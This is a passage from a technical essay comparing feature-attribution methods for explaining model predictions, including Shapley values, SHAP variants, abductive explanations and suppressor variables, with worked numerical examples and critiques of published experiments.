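A third model adds up the scores for all aspects of a beer and caps the total at 1. One review describes an amazing appearance (1), a good smell (0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. Camburu and colleagues give the minimal sufficient subset as {"amazing", "appearance"}, since those two words alone produce a score of 1. "Amazing" with either of the other aspect words would also be sufficient, because it would then describe that aspect. None of these subsets contains "good" or "bad", so they don't show that the scores for smell and taste cancelled out.

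The published Shapley values do slightly better. They give weight to all six words, with opposite signs for "good" and "bad", but they don't show that the smell and the taste cancel exactly.

Because of cases like these, Camburu and colleagues want designers to state what each explainer is meant to measure. They also suggest showing users both types of explanation. For the review with "good" and "nice", a reader would then learn that "nice" was enough for the prediction, and that the model also responds to "good", though it was redundant here.

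### Abductive explanations

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), who work on explanations with logical guarantees, go further in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They argue that Shapley values can be misleading about which features matter, even when computed exactly.

Their standard is the abductive explanation, a stricter relative of the minimal sufficient subset. Camburu and colleagues test a set of words by deleting the others. An abductive explanation has to survive every possible replacement. Write a for the input and f for the model. A set S is sufficient if

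for every input x: whenever xᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S, f(x) = f(a)

and it is an abductive explanation if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. One prediction can have several abductive explanations. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of them and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

Relevance can also be defined by what would change the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can alter the prediction when only they are changed. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a feature appears in some contrastive explanation exactly when it appears in some abductive one. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

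### One truth table

One of their examples is a Boolean function, in which every feature and the output are either 0 or 1. It is easier to follow as an invented lending rule, where a bank approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a job and also has a guarantor or savings. Of the eight possible applicants, the bank approves three: those with a job and savings, a job and a guarantor, or all three. The input to explain is (0, 0, 1), an applicant with savings but no job or guarantor, whom the bank rejects.

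Huang and Marques-Silva define the value function as the average output over all inputs that match the applicant on the known features, treating every input as equally likely.

| Known features | Matching applicants approved | v(S) | Guarantees rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 8 | 3/8 | No |
| Job | 0 of 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Guarantor | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | No |
| Savings | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | No |
| Job, guarantor | 0 of 2 | 0 | Yes |
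| Job, savings | 0 of 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Guarantor, savings | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | No |
| All three | 0 of 1 | 0 | Yes |

Her lack of a job is enough to guarantee rejection, and every other sufficient set contains it. The only abductive explanation is therefore {job}, so job is relevant, and guarantor and savings are irrelevant.

Savings nevertheless get a positive Shapley value. In two of the six orders, savings come first and raise the average from 3/8 to 1/2, a gain of 1/8. In one order, savings come after guarantor but before job and raise the average from 1/4 to 1/2. In the other three, job is already known and savings add nothing. The average gain is (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4) / 6 = 0.083. The same calculation gives −0.042 for guarantor and −0.417 for job. The three values sum to −0.375, the drop from the average output to the applicant's.

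### Worse cases

That example is fairly mild, because job still has by far the largest score. Huang and Marques-Silva also give a function of four features that returns 1 when the fourth is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1) it returns 0. The first three features guarantee this output, so the fourth is irrelevant. But the fourth gets a score of 0.17 while the others get −0.12 each, so ranking features by the absolute size of their scores puts the irrelevant one first.

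A relevant feature can also get a Shapley value of zero. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) describes a model that a college uses to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 4 or 7 if they study arts, depending on whether they come from a rural or an urban home, and 0 if they study anything else. The student being explained is in the honours programme, comes from an urban home and studies science, so the prediction is 1. Only the honours programme is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0, while the urban home gets 0.083 and science gets −0.5.

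The zero is an average of rises and falls that happen to cancel exactly. If nothing else is known, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number from 17/12 to 1, because arts students outside the programme are so busy. If her subject is already known to be science, the same fact raises it from 1/2 to 1. The Shapley value conceals these opposite effects, as the sufficient subset did in the beer review.

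In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) counts such cases across all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features. In 99.7% of the functions, at least one input has an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score. In 61.7%, at least one input has an irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one. An irrelevant feature has the largest score in only 1.9%. The share of inputs affected is smaller still, because a function counts if even one of its sixteen inputs is affected.

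*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also examines decision trees from other publications. One tree uses signs such as vomiting and neck stiffness to diagnose a disease. For 151 of its 768 possible inputs, an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one. The same is true for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a second tree, which judges whether fruit is ripe. These counts cover all possible combinations of feature values, so the shares may differ among real patients or fruit.

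### What the counterexamples refute

They leave the mathematics of the sharing rule intact, because the dummy axiom requires a zero attribution only for features that never change v(S), and savings do change it. Marques-Silva agrees, though an early version of the college paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In his 2026 talk, he says the theory of Shapley values is not wrong and blames the value function.

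Changing the sharing rule and leaving the value function v alone could also repair these examples. Leave-one-out, applied to the same averages, gives −1/2 for job and 0 for the other two features of the loan applicant. For the student, it gives 1/2 for the honours programme and 0 for the rest. It always gives an irrelevant feature zero. If a feature belongs to no abductive explanation, the remaining features contain one, which guarantees the prediction, so removing the feature changes nothing. But leave-one-out also gives zero to relevant features that can replace each other, as it does for the maximum of two equal inputs.

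The counterexamples do refute a common reading of the scores, that zero means a feature had no bearing on the prediction and a large score means it had a lot. The averages in the loan example account for the difference between the output of 0 and the typical output of 3/8. Learning that the applicant has savings makes approval more likely until one learns that she has no job, and 0.083 is a fair summary of that effect. Relevance concerns what keeps the output at 0, and her savings play no part in that.

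The college example shows the same difference between the two goals. Marques-Silva and Huang change the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. The score for the honours programme rises from 0 to 0.278, although the model's predictions for honours students are unchanged. They call this inscrutable, but the average prediction has fallen from 17/12 to 11/12, so a prediction of 1 is now above average instead of below it. A score meant to explain the distance from the average should therefore change, while a score meant to explain why the model predicted 1 rather than something else should not.

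In some cases, a user would also want to know about an irrelevant feature. In the medical tree, the presence of petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, is enough for one of the two diagnoses in some patients. Another patient gets the same diagnosis without petechiae. The feature is irrelevant for him, yet its Shapley value is −0.143, about three times the size of the scores for two relevant features. The negative score is evidence against the diagnosis, and a doctor reviewing the case might well want to see it. A sufficient set would leave the feature out, because it includes only features that guarantee the prediction.

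The complaint still matters. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper on Shapley explanations in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the one made for a particular applicant. But the statement holds only for features that have no influence on the expected output at any stage, which is a much stronger condition. A student who wants to know why the model predicted so few activities for her would be badly served by a contribution of 0 for the only feature that could change the prediction.

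SHAP's developers do not appear to have published a reply. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and its authors encourage people to read the public reviews. In their follow-up, they respond to critics who questioned their definition of relevance. They say that they took it from 1990s research on logical abduction, and that counting only the sufficient sets with the fewest features would not help, because every feature that is irrelevant under their definition would remain so. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't show that an attribution has to agree with it.

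### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep the Shapley rule and replace the value function. The new one has only two values:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same prediction, and v(S) = 0 otherwise

For a numerical output, "the same" means within a chosen tolerance. In the loan example, v(S) is 1 for the four sets that contain job and 0 for the other four. Adding job to a set therefore always raises v by 1, and the corrected scores are 1 for job and 0 for guarantor and savings. The student's scores are also 1, 0 and 0, whatever the model predicts for arts students outside the programme.

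For the first film review, the same method gives "very" and "good" 1/2 each and "nice" 0. Only sets with both "very" and "good" guarantee a score of 0.9, so whichever of the two is added second contributes 1. The Shapley rule can thus produce either of the ground truths that Camburu and colleagues describe. It gives average contributions when the value function uses expected or blanked-out scores, and a weighted version of the sufficient subset when it uses guarantees.

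Létoffé and colleagues prove that the corrected scores are zero for all the irrelevant features and only those. They also list this among the properties a value function ought to have, and they define "misleading" as lacking it. The proof therefore shows that the new scores meet their specification, but it isn't independent evidence that the old scores were wrong, because those had a different specification. Still, Camburu and colleagues were asking for a specification stated in advance, and few explainers have one.

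The new scores sum to 1, so they no longer divide up the difference between the prediction and a reference value, and they are additive only with respect to the guarantee. They are never negative, so they cannot show that the absence of petechiae counts against a diagnosis. But they work for predictions that are categories, which cannot be meaningfully averaged.

With numerical outputs, the tolerance can decide the result. The 2025 paper's main example is a tree with two yes-or-no features. It returns 1 if the first feature is 1. If the first is 0, it returns −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. At (1, 1) the ordinary Shapley values are 0 and 1/4, though only the first feature is supposed to matter. But the paper sets the tolerance at 0.5, so by its own definition an output of 3/2 counts as the same as 1. The second feature alone would then guarantee the prediction, and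 the corrected scores would be 1/2 each. Getting the intended scores of 1 and 0 requires a smaller tolerance. A later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), avoids the problem by using the same tree but requiring the outputs to be equal.

Guarantees also take a lot of computation to check. For some kinds of logical circuit, a fast algorithm exists for ordinary Shapley values, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for them is likely to exist. They offer a less demanding method called sSHAP, which runs the SHAP software on a modified model that outputs only whether the prediction has stayed the same. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in all, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and sSHAP never did. But sSHAP carries no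 guarantee. For the lending rule, whose output is already a yes or no, it only reverses the signs of the original scores, so savings still get a non-zero score.

A newer tool, nuSHAP, keeps the all-or-nothing value function but checks it against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set of features counts as sufficient if every row in the sample that matches the input on those features has the same prediction as the input. Marques-Silva compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 1 when the top features agree and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.05 for a set of insurance records and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Tools with different targets would be expected to disagree, so low agreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. The results also depend on the choice of sample.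 If no other row shares the applicant's exact income, income alone will count as sufficient, even if the model would have made a different prediction for someone else with the same income.

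## A feature the model ignores: interventional and conditional Shapley values

Létoffé and colleagues kept the Shapley rule but used a new value function. The two most widely used value functions, the interventional and the conditional, can also give different attributions for the same prediction, even when the model uses only one feature.

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model receives x₂ but ignores it. In the data, both features are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.8. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley values of the two features must sum to 1.

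| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the entry for x₂ alone differs. Among cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ averages 0.8, so the conditional value function returns 0.8. The interventional value function draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0, so it returns 0.

With interventional values, x₂ adds nothing whether it comes first or second, and the Shapley values are (1, 0). With conditional values, x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so the Shapley values are (0.6, 0.4). The conditional results can look stranger at (1, −1), where the model still returns 1 but x₂ = −1 suggests a low value of x₁. The Shapley values there are (1.4, −0.4).

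Both calculations are exact. The 0.4 measures how much learning x₂ improves a guess about the output, averaged over the two orders. It does not measure the effect of altering x₂, which is zero because the model ignores x₂.

### Credit for unused features

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values with a similar example. A model takes x and y and returns y². Nearly all rows in the data are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a tiny fraction are (5, 5). The output at (5, 5) is 25, and the average over the data is about 2.5, so the attributions must sum to about 22.5. Since x = 5 occurs only alongside y = 5, knowing either feature is enough to determine the output. The feature added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature about 11.25, although the model never uses x. An organisation that had prohibited the use of x might see that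 score and wrongly conclude that the model used it.

They found the same thing in a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress in a year, and the trained model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven still got non-zero conditional scores.

Part of that result arises because they estimated the conditional averages by averaging over patients who matched on the known features. With continuous measurements, hardly anyone matches. If all of a patient's values are unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives all ten features equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Counting near matches helps, but the attributions then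 depend on how near a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide. The 0.4 in the opening example, however, follows from the true distribution, so more data would not remove it.

Their example of a failure of linearity is less convincing. If the model returns y² + x, the output at (5, 5) is 30, the average is about 3.5, and each feature gets 13.25. They compare this with the scores for y in two separate models, 22.5 for y² and 0 for x. But in each of those calculations, they list only the feature the model uses. With both features listed throughout, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires. The example does show that a conditional score depends on which other features the analyst lists, including ones the model ignores. Interventional scores do not change when the analyst adds an unused feature to the list.

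### Four Shapley values for one applicant

Merrick and Taly use a hiring example to show that one prediction can have many different Shapley values. Of a removal firm's applicants, 10% are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are men who lift well. One model recommends every man, and a second recommends only men who lift well. Both give a score of 1 to a man who lifts well.

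| How absent features are filled in | First model: male, lifting | Second model: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| From applicants who match on the known features (conditional) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| From all applicants (interventional) | 0.10, 0 | 0.050, 0.450 |
| From all applicants, each feature separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| From all combinations, equally likely | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

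The first model uses only sex to select, but the conditional scores make lifting look equally important. The second and third rows differ because drawing features separately also breaks the correlation among the absent features, which changes the average output from 0.5 to 0.45.

Every row satisfies the four Shapley axioms for its own value function. The uniqueness theorem still gives a single sharing rule once v is fixed, so Sundararajan and Najmi overstate the problem when they conclude that having several Shapley values makes the result "meaningless". But "the Shapley value of this prediction" does not refer to a particular set of numbers until v is specified.

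### Baseline Shapley

Their remedy is Baseline Shapley, which applies the Shapley rule to the baseline value function. A feature the model ignores never changes v(S), so it gets zero attribution. The method's uniqueness theorem relies on demand monotonicity, and its axioms are about the model f, so it also covers the step from f to v.

The proof reduces attribution to cost sharing, a problem from economics. It first shifts each feature, and flips it if needed, so that the baseline becomes zero and the input has no negative entries. This step leaves the attributions unchanged because they must not depend on units or on where a scale starts. The proof then adds a linear function steep enough to make the output rise with every feature. Because attributions are linear in the function being explained, the added function's attributions can be subtracted at the end. This leaves two cost-sharing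 problems, for which an earlier theorem by Friedman and Moulin singles out one rule.

The theorem takes the baseline as given, and the scores depend heavily on it. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), a baseline of zeros gives x₁ a score of 1. If the baseline value of x₁ is −1, the score is 2. If it is 1, the score is 0, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. A rejected loan applicant cannot make herself younger, so a baseline with her own age would keep age out of the explanation and direct her to things she can change. The same baseline would also hide any penalty the model applies for age, which is a serious drawback if the lender chooses the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that a baseline takes effort to choose and interpret, and that sometimes no choice is compelling. For those cases they suggest averaging over baselines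 drawn from the data, which gives the interventional values.

Averaging still guarantees that unused features get zero, but it can lose symmetry. In the hiring example, the second model treats its two features identically and the applicant has both, yet the interventional scores are 0.05 and 0.45. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this kind of result because the scores explain why an output differs from the average, and a value far from its average contributes more to that difference. Most applicants are men, so being male contributes little to the difference between this applicant's output and the average.

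### The causal argument for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues also make the best-known argument that interventional values are the right ones in principle. It draws on Judea Pearl's theory of causation and runs as follows:

1. Observing a value is different from setting it. If an applicant's income and debt have a common cause, learning her income tells us something about her debt. Setting her income to some figure does not. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x.
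2. A model's inputs are distinct from the facts they record. An applicant's income is a fact about her, while the income field is a number on a form. The two normally agree, but anyone can type in a different number.
3. The input fields cause the output and do not affect one another. Changing the income field leaves the debt field alone, however income and debt are related in the world.
4. To measure the effect of the fields in S, we therefore set them to the applicant's values and let the others vary as they usually do. The expected output is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which is the interventional value function.

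One strength of the argument is that it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. It also reverses the usual view of SHAP. Janzing and colleagues hold that Lundberg and Lee's interventional approximation was right and their conditional definition was wrong. They warn other researchers against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

The argument is sound if the question is how the output responds to changes in the inputs, but it does not apply if the question is what observing an input's value suggests about the output.

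### Two accuracy tests that assume their answers

The improvement they had in mind came from Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. In their view, v(S) should be as close as possible to the prediction when only the features in S are known. They take the conditional average as the target because it is the best guess under the usual measure, squared error.

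They simulated data for which they could calculate conditional Shapley values accurately, and compared these values with the output of Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, which treats features as independent. In the simplest experiment, with three features and a linear model, their methods were more accurate when the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder experiment with ten features, the average error was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for their best method.

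Janzing and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result. They used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. Interventional values came much closer to this than conditional ones, both in simulations and on smartphone motion data.

Neither experiment can show whether interventional or conditional Shapley values are correct, because each used one of them as the ground truth. One experiment used weight times distance from the average, which is the definition of the interventional Shapley value for a linear model. In the other, Aas and colleagues scored Kernel SHAP against conditional values. Both experiments do show that the two quantities differ and by how much.

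The choice between interventional and conditional values can change the explanation a customer receives. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, summing the scores within groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. They trust their own answer more because of their simulations, but those measured accuracy only against conditional values. Both answers could be right if customers with such transactions tend to get high predictions and changing those entries alone would lower this customer's prediction.

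### Impossible inputs

The interventional calculation combines some of one person's values with some of another's, which can produce a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard this as the clearest reason to avoid the method. Training doesn't constrain the model's outputs on such inputs, so they may be erratic, but they still count towards the explanation of an ordinary prediction.

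A second objection concerns models that differ only on impossible inputs. Suppose the correlation in the opening example rises to 1, so that x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then return the same output on every possible input. Their interventional scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but their conditional scores are both (0.5, 0.5).

This makes it possible to hide a bias. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its overall interventional score for sex fell to zero, but the two models had similar conditional scores. An auditor who saw only the interventional scores might think the retraining had removed a bias, even though the predictions had barely changed.

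Still, f and g will give different answers if a data-entry error or a change in policy ever makes the two features differ. Only the interventional scores show which feature each model uses.

Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. Each data point has 20 features, which are noisy readings of a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 1% of points, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed much less often. Interventional values go wrong when the calculation combines two normal points with different hidden values, because the mixture looks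 like an outlier.

This is the most persuasive case for conditional values, since anyone asking why the detector flagged a point would want to know about those five features. But a narrower comparison should also fix the problem. If we draw values for the absent features only from normal points with the same hidden value, swapping any of the other fifteen changes little except noise. So the example counts against drawing those values from all the data, and less clearly against setting inputs.

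### Interventions in the world

Janzing and colleagues consider changing the fields on a form. One could instead consider changing the applicant, whose other characteristics might change as a result. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using causal knowledge to explain individual predictions. It defines v(S) as the expected output after a real-world intervention that sets the features in S and so also affects anything they cause.

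In the opening example, the Shapley values then depend on why the two features are correlated. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.8, and the Shapley values are (0.6, 0.4). If x₁ causes x₂, or some third factor causes both, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the values are (1, 0). This approach suits an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she actually paid off her debts. But it requires a causal account of the features, and two analysts with different accounts can get different scores for the same model. The proposal to introduce causes before their effects requires similar knowledge, but it changes the sharing rule rather than the value function.

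### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues try to settle the dispute by recommending interventional values to people who want to understand a particular model and conditional values to people who want to understand the process that generated the data. They test the first recommendation on loan data and the second on gene data.

For the loans, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club records to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

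That outcome was certain in advance, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. A feature's interventional score is therefore exactly the change in log-odds from setting it to its average. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value into an interventional part and a part due to dependence between features, and compares rankings on a linear model of house prices. The best ranking depends on the replacement value. Ordinary interventional values do best if the test replaces features with their overall averages, while the interventional part of the split does best if the test uses conditional averages.

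Chen and colleagues took activity levels for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because the conditional values also credited genes that the lasso had dropped.

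Then they tried an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Interventional values for this model did about as well as conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. A biologist who wants to learn about the data can therefore get much the same benefit by choosing a different model. With either approach, a gene can be given credit just because it is correlated with one that matters.

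The division works well for the applicant who wants to know which entries on her form count against her. The label "true to the data" is less accurate, because conditional values still describe the model's output. In the opening example, they would be 0.6 and 0.4 even if the outcome had nothing to do with either feature. Frye and colleagues show that conditional values also describe the data when the model's predicted probabilities are correct. As a check, they trained 1,024 random forests to predict LSD use, one for each subset of ten yes-or-no features, and measured how much each feature improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with the conditional values for a single forest. Conditional values for a poor model may not describe the data, and even with a good model, a feature unrelated to the outcome can get credit.

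"True to the model" is also ambiguous, as the retrained income model shows. It could mean true to the formula, or true to how the model treats the people it is applied to. An auditor looking for discrimination may care about both. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values can help such an auditor. They fitted a model of five-year mortality to health records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Conditional values still gave weight to body mass index, and would do the same for a protected characteristic that a model picked up through proxies. They add that simply checking correlations could also find such proxies.

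But the auditor can't tell from a conditional score for sex whether the model uses sex, a proxy for it, or a legitimate qualification that is more common among men. An interventional score identifies the first case and gives zero in the other two. Conditional scores can also understate a model's reliance on sex, as in the hiring example, where they made a rule based purely on sex look half based on ability. The auditor needs both kinds of score and a separate judgment about which qualifications are legitimate.

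Chen and colleagues are right that neither value function is best for every purpose. Users still have to work out what they are asking, and some questions, such as which genes cause a response, need more than either function provides. The example also shows the limits of Lundberg and Lee's original position, because (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) are both Shapley values, so the instruction to compute Shapley values doesn't determine which one to use. The model ignores x₂, which is easy to check, so anyone who reads 0.4 as a measure of how much the model uses x₂ has been misled.

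### Practice in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) says that conditional values have "become standard". *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) says that the interventional version has become dominant and that the most popular software uses it. The software is the better guide to everyday use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026), which prefers conditional values for its own purposes, also reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for decision trees, use interventional values by default.

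TreeSHAP's second option takes the distribution of absent features from the structure of the tree. People sometimes treat this as a way to get conditional values, but Aas and colleagues found it little better than Kernel SHAP at estimating them, and worse in some experiments. The labels also cause confusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which calculates both versions with SHAP's linear explainer, gets two positions backwards, listing Aas and colleagues among the supporters of interventional values and Sundararajan and Najmi among the supporters of conditional ones.

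Conditional values can take a long time to compute, which has been one reason to avoid them. Since v(S) is the best guess of the output from the features in S, it can be estimated by any regression model trained to predict the output from those features. Training a separate regression for each subset usually gives better estimates than training one for all of them, but it can take a very long time. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. On a dataset of shellfish measurements with eight features, TabPFN was about 3% more accurate than the best earlier method and took 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although the two ran on different hardware. On census data with 14 features, and so 16,384 subsets, it was slightly less accurate than the best tree-based method,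 and explaining 162 predictions still took three days, compared with 35 days for the tree-based method.

The true values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measure accuracy by the squared gap between v(S) and the actual prediction. On the shellfish data, this gap is 9.14 for the interventional calculation and 1.14 for TabPFN. Conditional averages minimise the gap by definition, so the comparison shows how strongly the measurements are correlated, but not which target is better.

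Merrick and Taly provided confidence intervals for the attributions of single predictions. Newer methods provide them for a feature's importance across a whole population, with either kind of value. Gnasso's method measures importance by dividing up the variance of the model's output. He tested it on a model much like the opening example, f = 2x₁ + x₃, where the unused x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true importance of x₂ is 1.28 with conditional values and 0 with interventional ones. In 60 simulated datasets, the conditional interval for x₂ excluded zero every time, and the interventional one did so in 5% of cases, as it should. Both results were correct. In Gnasso's view the two methods estimate different quantities, so a narrow interval doesn't show whether the analyst picked the right one.

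The conditional 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 77% of the simulations for x₁ and 70% for x₂. The shortfall persists in larger samples when the correlation is 0.9, and Gnasso recommends scoring such strongly correlated features as a group. In the opening example, grouping would give the pair a score of 1 under either value function. Grouping doesn't always make the two value functions agree, since the mortgage scores that pointed in opposite directions were already group totals.

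Whitehouse and colleagues provide intervals for the average absolute or squared interventional score. Most work applies the interventional value function to a fitted model, but they apply it to the true average outcome for people with given features. They therefore study the data with a value function that Chen and colleagues classify as suited to studying the model. This makes impossible inputs a more serious problem. A fitted model returns a prediction for a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience, but no data can be used to estimate the average outcome for people who cannot exist. The method therefore has to assume that every combination of features the calculation creates could occur.

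## A feature unrelated to the outcome: suppressor variables

A model can also depend heavily on a feature unrelated to the outcome it predicts. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so the same reading may be ordinary in an old patient and worrying in a young one. A good model therefore adjusts the reading for age, even though age alone does not help predict who has the disease.

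Age is a suppressor variable in this example. It has no statistical association with the outcome, but it improves predictions because the model can use it to remove irrelevant variation from an informative feature.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpreting a model's behaviour requires knowing about its data. A model that adds two features may be combining two independent pieces of evidence or using one feature to cancel noise in the other, and the formula is the same in both cases.

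### A patient with average blood pressure

Their simplest case, Example B, has an outcome Y and two features. X₂ is independent of Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is f = x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y exactly. To match the medical story, let Y be the severity of the disease, X₁ the patient's blood pressure relative to the average, and X₂ how much younger the patient is than average. The disease raises blood pressure and youth lowers it.

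Suppose Y and X₂ are standard normal, and a patient has y = 1 and x₂ = 1, so x₁ = 0. Her blood pressure is average for the population but high for someone her age, and the model correctly returns 1. The average output is 0, so there is 1 unit to divide between the two features.

| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
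| Both | 1 | 1 |

Both features average 0 in the whole population. In the interventional column, knowing only x₁ therefore gives 0 + 0 = 0, and knowing only x₂ gives 0 + 1 = 1. Youth adds 1 in either order and blood pressure adds 0, so the Shapley values are (0, 1).

The conditional column uses only matching patients. Among those with x₁ = 0, Y equals X₂, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average of Y is 0. The average is also 0 among patients with x₂ = 1, because age is unrelated to the disease. Each feature therefore adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

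Youth gets all the credit in the interventional column and half in the conditional column. A different sharing rule would change these results only if it violated an axiom. In the interventional column, x₁ never changes v(S), so completeness and the dummy axiom force (0, 1). In the conditional column, the two features add the same amount to every set, so completeness and symmetry force (0.5, 0.5).

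Suppose instead that the two features were independent and the outcome was their sum. The model would be the same, and its interventional values at the input (0, 1) would still be 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Few people would object to these values, because x₂ would then be evidence about the outcome.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a test that attributions like these fail. An explainer has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the outcome:

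if feature j gets a non-zero score, then Xⱼ and Y are not statistically independent

An estimated score counts as nonzero only if its difference from zero is statistically significant. An explainer can have the property and still give zero to a feature that is associated with the outcome, for example because the model ignores it. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of attribution.

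In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out which explainers have this property in a slightly more general case. The outcome is one of two classes, coded −1 and 1. The first feature is the class plus noise, and the second is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. The best linear model gives the second feature a non-zero weight whenever the correlation is not zero.

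LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of Shapley value then give the suppressor credit. (The published formula for Integrated Gradients is wrong for a linear model, but the conclusion holds.) Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become, fails in the same way.

Looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because a suppressor can rank highest. With a correlation of −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is 0.90 and the informative feature's is 0.44 (printed as 0.42 in the paper).

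Some methods do give the suppressor zero. One, called Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In Example B, blood pressure scores 1 and youth scores 0. But Pattern gives one set of scores for the whole model, so it cannot explain why this patient got a 1.

### Experiments with hidden signals

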